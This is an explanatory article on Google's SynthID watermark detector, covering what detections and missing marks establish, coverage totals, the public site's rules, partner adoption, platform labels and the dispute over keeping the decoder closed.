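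At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector would wrongly flag five of every 5,000 unmarked photographs. If all five of Full Fact's images really were unmarked, and Full Fact found them among far fewer than 5,000 unmarked photographs, the true rate for such photographs was probably higher than 0.1%.

### What a mark does and doesn't establish

A correct detection shows that a participating AI tool made or edited the file. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for checks in Gemini, says "generated or edited". Gizmodo overlooked the possibility of editing in November 2025, when it told readers that if Gemini finds the watermark in a photo, "you know it's not real".

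A SynthID mark doesn't by itself show that a scene never happened. The pictures of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg that Gizmodo discussed were fake, but a genuine photograph of a flood would also carry a mark if somebody had used AI to remove a litter bin from it. Full Fact found SynthID marks in both the pictures and the sound of four videos that seemed to show Muslims praying in the middle of British streets, but cautioned that a watermark can't show how much of a clip was made with AI. Showing that a scene never happened takes other evidence, such as an earlier version of the photograph or a witness.

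A watermark also does not indicate intent, since an openly labelled illustration in a school project and a forged picture of a dying senator can carry the same one.

The absence of a mark proves even less. The file may be genuine, but it may also come from one of the many AI tools that don't use SynthID. Editing may have made the mark too faint to detect, or somebody may have removed it. The user may have chosen the wrong company's checker. Even Google's own AI can leave no detectable mark. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warned that some edits may be too small to mark, such as a new colour for a small flower in the background. A change that small would hardly matter in most news photographs, but it could completely change the meaning of a photograph of a document or a number plate.

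### The worry about false confidence

Most people who use a detector want to know whether a picture is real, but SynthID does not determine that. In the Time opinion piece *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) argues that these tools may leave people worse off by creating false confidence in content marked as genuine. The Polish technology magazine iMagazine made a similar complaint days after Google opened the detector's website to the public. Its article *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026) calls the detector a trap that will give malicious people the best certificate of authenticity.

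Finding no watermark is weak evidence that a picture is not AI-generated when many AI-generated pictures have no detectable mark. As a rough example, if half of the suspicious pictures in circulation are AI-generated and a detector can find a mark in 40% of those, finding no mark lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 37.5%. If detectable marks spread to 90% of AI-generated pictures, that chance falls to about 9%, and people might reasonably start to rely on the result. But the remaining 10% will include the work of people who deliberately avoided or removed the watermark, so wider marking could make people trust the result more without making the detector any better at catching careful deceivers.

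Fact-checkers' experience is the best reply to Ziv. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its stories debunking fake images because it is convenient, but doesn't recommend relying on it alone. A tool that catches only careless fakes still saves people who work this way a great deal of time, and when it finds nothing, they carry on with their other checks. Payne and McCullough both worked this way on the McConnell pictures.

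The danger depends largely on who uses the detector. Google has now given it to everyone, so the wording of its answers matters a good deal. Gemini's third answer to The Intercept included a warning that another company's AI might have made the picture. Its second answer called a doctored picture authentic, which no watermark detector could establish, and a reader with no other evidence would have had little reason to doubt it.

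## How much content is marked, and who can check it?

As more AI-generated content carries a watermark, a missing watermark becomes better evidence that content wasn't made by AI. By its own count, Google marks a very large amount of content, but it hasn't said what share of its AI-generated output that is.

### Google's running total

Google has given four totals since it announced SynthID Detector:

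| Date | Total so far | Unit | Average daily increase since the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2025 | over 10 billion | pieces of content | n/a |
| 20 November 2025 | over 20 billion | pieces of content | about 54 million |
| 19 May 2026 | over 100 billion | images and videos | about 444 million |
| 7 October 2026 | over 180 billion | images and videos | about 567 million |

The first total comes from Google's announcement of the detector, and the second from *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025). The later two appear in news reports, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) and *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026).

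The change of unit matters because a "piece of content" could be a paragraph of text or a song, while Gowal and colleagues, writing in October 2025, counted "over ten billion images and video frames". An eight-second clip at 24 frames per second has 192 frames, so ten billion frames could come from only about 52 million such clips. If Google still counts frames when it reports "images and videos", its figure of 180 billion represents far fewer than 180 billion files.

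There is weak evidence that the marked total counts video frames individually. Google said in May 2026 that its image model Nano Banana had made over 50 billion images in the past year, according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026). The marked total rose by about 90 billion over the same year. Other image tools and video would have to account for the remaining 40 billion, which is more plausible if the total counts frames (about 208 million eight-second clips) than if it counts whole videos. It is also unclear whether the October total includes content that partner companies marked.

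The total for audio, which Google counts by duration, grew even faster, from 60,000 years in May 2026 to 240,000 in October. Synthetic speech may explain much of the growth, since Google also marks the voice in its live translation model, according to PPC Land. Google's recent totals don't include text.

None of these figures measures coverage, the share of Google's AI-generated content that is marked. Google could have marked 180 billion items out of 181 billion or out of 360 billion. The Nano Banana figure is one of the few that give some indication of how much Google's models produce, but it doesn't show whether Google marked every one of those images.

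### Is all of Google's AI imagery marked?

Gowal and colleagues write that their system marks "all of Google's AI-generated imagery". They designed it to do this, and the claim is plausible because a single encoder works on any model's output. However, there are exceptions, some of which appear in the same paper.

One exception is for images with too little detail. Gowal and colleagues explain that software can recognise nearly uniform images from basic statistics and leave them unmarked, because a faint pattern would be visible. Google's help page for the Gemini app also lists "Not enough details to watermark" as a reason for an unclear result, and gives very simple or abstract content as an example. The other exception is for very small edits, which may not carry a detectable mark.

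The first exception, for nearly uniform images, is mostly harmless because a plain blue square won't fool anyone. But a forged receipt or a fake screenshot of a text message may also be mostly white. Gowal and colleagues give no threshold for "nearly uniform", so an outsider can't tell whether such a forgery would get a mark.

Google tells users on the same help page that if Gemini finds no watermark, the picture or video "wasn't created or edited by Google AI". This claim is too strong, because the next point on the page lists exceptions.

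Google later began using Content Credentials, the second layer that the EU's Code requires for pictures. In November 2025, Kohli and Richardson announced that images from Nano Banana Pro would carry the credentials in the Gemini app, Google Ads and Google's cloud service, and said they hoped to extend them to more products. PPC Land reports that Google's advertising tools now add both layers to every image and video they generate.

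An outsider could test coverage without Google's internal records by generating pictures in each Google product and running the unedited files through the detector. If the detector found a mark in all of 300 pictures from one product, the unmarked share for that product would probably be below 1%. The Gemini app allows about ten image checks a day, so this would take one person a month per product. No outside group appears to have published such an audit.

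### Text from the Gemini API

Many people read text generated by Gemini without using Gemini directly, because other companies' software requests it through Google's API. It was surprisingly hard to find out whether that text is watermarked.

In summer 2026 a developer asked on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The developer runs a small game company in the EU and uses Gemini to write scenes. The company had to make sure the text was marked, and EU guidelines let it rely on the model provider's watermark if there was one. Google's documentation didn't make clear whether there was.

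A Google representative first replied that API text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. In August, after checking with the team, the representative posted a correction saying that API text does carry SynthID, as does text from AI Studio and Antigravity, two of Google's developer tools. Other developers then asked about particular models and when the marking had begun. Google later replied without giving dates, referred them to a compliance site and added that forum replies aren't legal advice.

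API text is therefore probably marked, but the best public evidence is a corrected forum post. The later reply confirmed that developers can't check for themselves, because no public or self-service tool can find the watermark in API text. Google had said in May 2025 that text detection would reach its original portal within weeks. In the forum, it gave no release date for text support in its cloud service.

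### From a waiting list to a public website

Google opened SynthID Detector to early testers on 20 May 2025 and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. The tool looked mainly for marks from Google's own AI, so it would not have flagged a ChatGPT picture, as AIhub's *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* (2025) pointed out the following month.

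The public got its first checker on 20 November 2025, when the Gemini app began to accept images for checking. Video followed on 18 December, and audio by May 2026. That month Google brought image checks to three Search features (Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search) and announced them for Chrome. It also introduced a detection API on Google Cloud for trusted partners. 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio* names Shutterstock, Avid and Canva among them.

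Kohli told The Verge in May 2026 that Google had scrapped the separate website (Weatherbed, 2026, *Google is trying to make deepfake detection more accessible for everyone*). This would have left people who avoid generative AI with no way to check for Google's marks except through Google's generative AI. But Google opened the website to everyone on 7 October 2026.

By then the EU and Californian duties to offer a public detector had applied for 66 days. These laws may have influenced Google, but the dates alone don't prove it, and Google had already said in 2025 that it intended to open the portal more widely.

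### The public site's rules

The site is free and available worldwide, but only in English at launch. Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons asked Google whether people could log in another way or check a file without an account, and a representative repeated that these three were the only options.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, sets out the other terms:

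- The site accepts 20 file formats: 11 for images, three for video and six for audio. It doesn't take text.
- Each user has a daily limit, and the terms forbid bulk checking by software.
- Google deletes the upload once it returns the result, but keeps a "media signature", a kind of fingerprint of the file, for 24 hours.
- There are two possible results, "Watermark detected" and "Watermark not detected". For video and audio, the site also shows which segments carry the mark.

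For images, the public site reports only whether there is a watermark. The 2025 portal was supposed to highlight the areas of a picture most likely to contain one. That feature would help a fact-checker when someone has used AI to add one person to a photo of a real crowd.

The site also gives little information about where a file came from. Constantin reports that Google's sample result describes a video as "made or edited with Google AI". This identifies the company but not the model or app, and doesn't distinguish a wholly synthetic video from a retouched one. The image watermark's payload has room for a model identifier, so the watermark may contain more information than the user sees.

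### A million checks a day

Google handles more than a million requests a day to check content in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome. Use has grown quickly. Between November 2025 and May 2026, people made about 50 million checks in the Gemini app, or roughly 280,000 a day.

The number of checks is still tiny beside the amount of marked content. Google's total rose by 80 billion items from 19 May to 7 October 2026, or about 570 million a day, which is about 570 new items for each check. But checks and items aren't directly comparable, because a check might concern a real photograph or a picture that a thousand other people have already checked, and an "item" might be a single frame of video.

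Even an accurate ratio would be a poor measure of success. Most AI-generated pictures are probably birthday cards, product mock-ups and abandoned drafts that nobody needs to investigate. A single check can also inform many people, as when Snopes found the mark in the fake hospital picture of Mitch McConnell. A more useful measure would be how often somebody checks a deceptive picture before it spreads widely, but Google's request count doesn't show that.

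### Which other companies use SynthID

Other AI companies have begun to adopt SynthID, which helps with the problem that each watermark needs its own detector. The public site recognises marks from some of them:

| Company | What it marks with SynthID | Does the public site detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Video from its Cosmos models, since 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, since May 2026 | Yes |
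| Kakao, a South Korean internet company | Not specified when Google announced the partnership in May 2026 | Yes |
| ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices | Not specified when Google announced the partnership in May 2026 | Not listed |
| Apple | Not specified | "Soon" |

OpenAI is the most important addition, because ChatGPT is a common source of AI-generated pictures. ElevenLabs is the most conspicuous absence, because cloned voices are an obvious tool for fraud and lack the visible errors, such as merged fingers, that can expose a fake picture. ElevenLabs may not have started to mark its audio yet, or Google's site may not be ready to read the marks.

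The public site is also more useful than Gemini or OpenAI's checker, each of which recognises only its own company's marks. It is the better place to start for someone who doesn't know which company's AI made a picture.

Several large producers still don't use SynthID. Meta marks its images with its own Content Seal, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has a separate detector for content from its apps, according to EBU (2026), a guide by the European Broadcasting Union. Image generators that people download and run on their own computers may not add any mark. If Google's site finds no mark, that therefore rules out many more AI sources than it would have a year earlier, but many others remain possible.

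### What viewers see without checking

Most people who scroll past a video will never upload it to a detector. For them, the watermark is useful only if a platform reads it and displays a label.

YouTube automatically labels a video when it finds a SynthID mark or Content Credentials showing that the video is AI-generated, and the uploader can't change the label, according to PPC Land. This is probably the best use of the watermark for ordinary viewers because they don't have to suspect a video or check it themselves. It is also relatively easy for Google, which owns both YouTube and the detector.

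Other platforms are less reliable. Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tried to get AI-generated content past their labelling systems. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (2025), he reports that saving a video to a laptop and uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on. Cropping also worked. He concludes that platforms seem willing to miss a large share of AI content from other companies' tools and rely on users to disclose it.

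A watermark could survive both of Mantzarlis's tricks, but a platform can find it only with access to the right detector. Google's Cloud API could provide that access, and PPC Land lists Snapchat's owner, Snap, among the early testers. But Google said in the forum thread that the API was in private preview and limited to images, so for now it is of little use to platforms where most AI-generated content is video.

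On 14 August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that Google would let users remove the visible mark, while the invisible SynthID mark would stay. The visible mark did little to stop deception because anyone could crop it out, as the creator of a viral Maduro picture did. But it helped when nobody was trying to deceive. If someone shares an AI-generated picture as a joke and others repost it without the caption, a visible mark can still alert the next viewer, but an invisible one helps only if that viewer or the platform checks for it.

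Companies can also label real photographs. Pixel phones attach Content Credentials to pictures as they are taken, and Google says that Instagram will use these to label pictures made with a camera. This could help people whose real photographs are called fake, provided the metadata is still attached when they upload them.

### The dispute over a closed detector

People can still check for Google's marks only through Google or a company it has chosen. There is no public decoder that they can run on their own computers, so "checking an image means handing it to the company that made the watermark", as PPC Land puts it. The public site, which opened after PPC Land wrote this, addresses its complaint about the waiting list but not this one.

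This dependence creates practical problems. A journalist may not want to upload a confidential source's video to Google, even if Google deletes the file and keeps only a signature for a day. An archive with a million photographs can't scan them under a daily limit. Google can also change the detector or withdraw it, as it apparently planned to do with the portal in May 2026. Without the decoder, independent researchers can't run the large tests needed to establish its error rates.

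Google DeepMind keeps the decoder closed for security reasons. Gowal and colleagues explain that attackers who have the decoder can easily calculate small changes to a picture that make the decoder miss the mark. An open decoder could also help them attack related versions that Google keeps private. Without the decoder, attackers have to alter a picture, submit it to the detector, see whether the mark is still detectable and try again. They can also use many of the detector's results to train an imitation of the decoder and practise on that.

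Some of the public site's irritating rules make this kind of trial and error harder. A daily limit slows it down, and Google can hardly enforce a limit without requiring accounts. The site also gives only two possible results, which are less useful to an attacker than an exact score, because a score would show whether each small change was helping.

Security is a convincing reason not to publish the decoder, even though the attack by Cao and colleagues suggests that secrecy doesn't fully protect the watermark. It is a much less convincing reason to avoid an outside audit. Google already shares detection with chosen partners, including the verification company GetReal Security, so it could give a few independent researchers enough access, under a confidentiality agreement, to measure coverage and errors. They could publish the rates without revealing how to defeat the watermark.

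Cryptography may eventually let everyone check content without Google. A company would sign the hidden message with a private key, and anyone could verify the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to forge new ones. Gowal and colleagues list this as future work and expect it to need larger payloads. The system would also have to tolerate the bit errors that editing causes, since a single wrong bit normally invalidates a signature.
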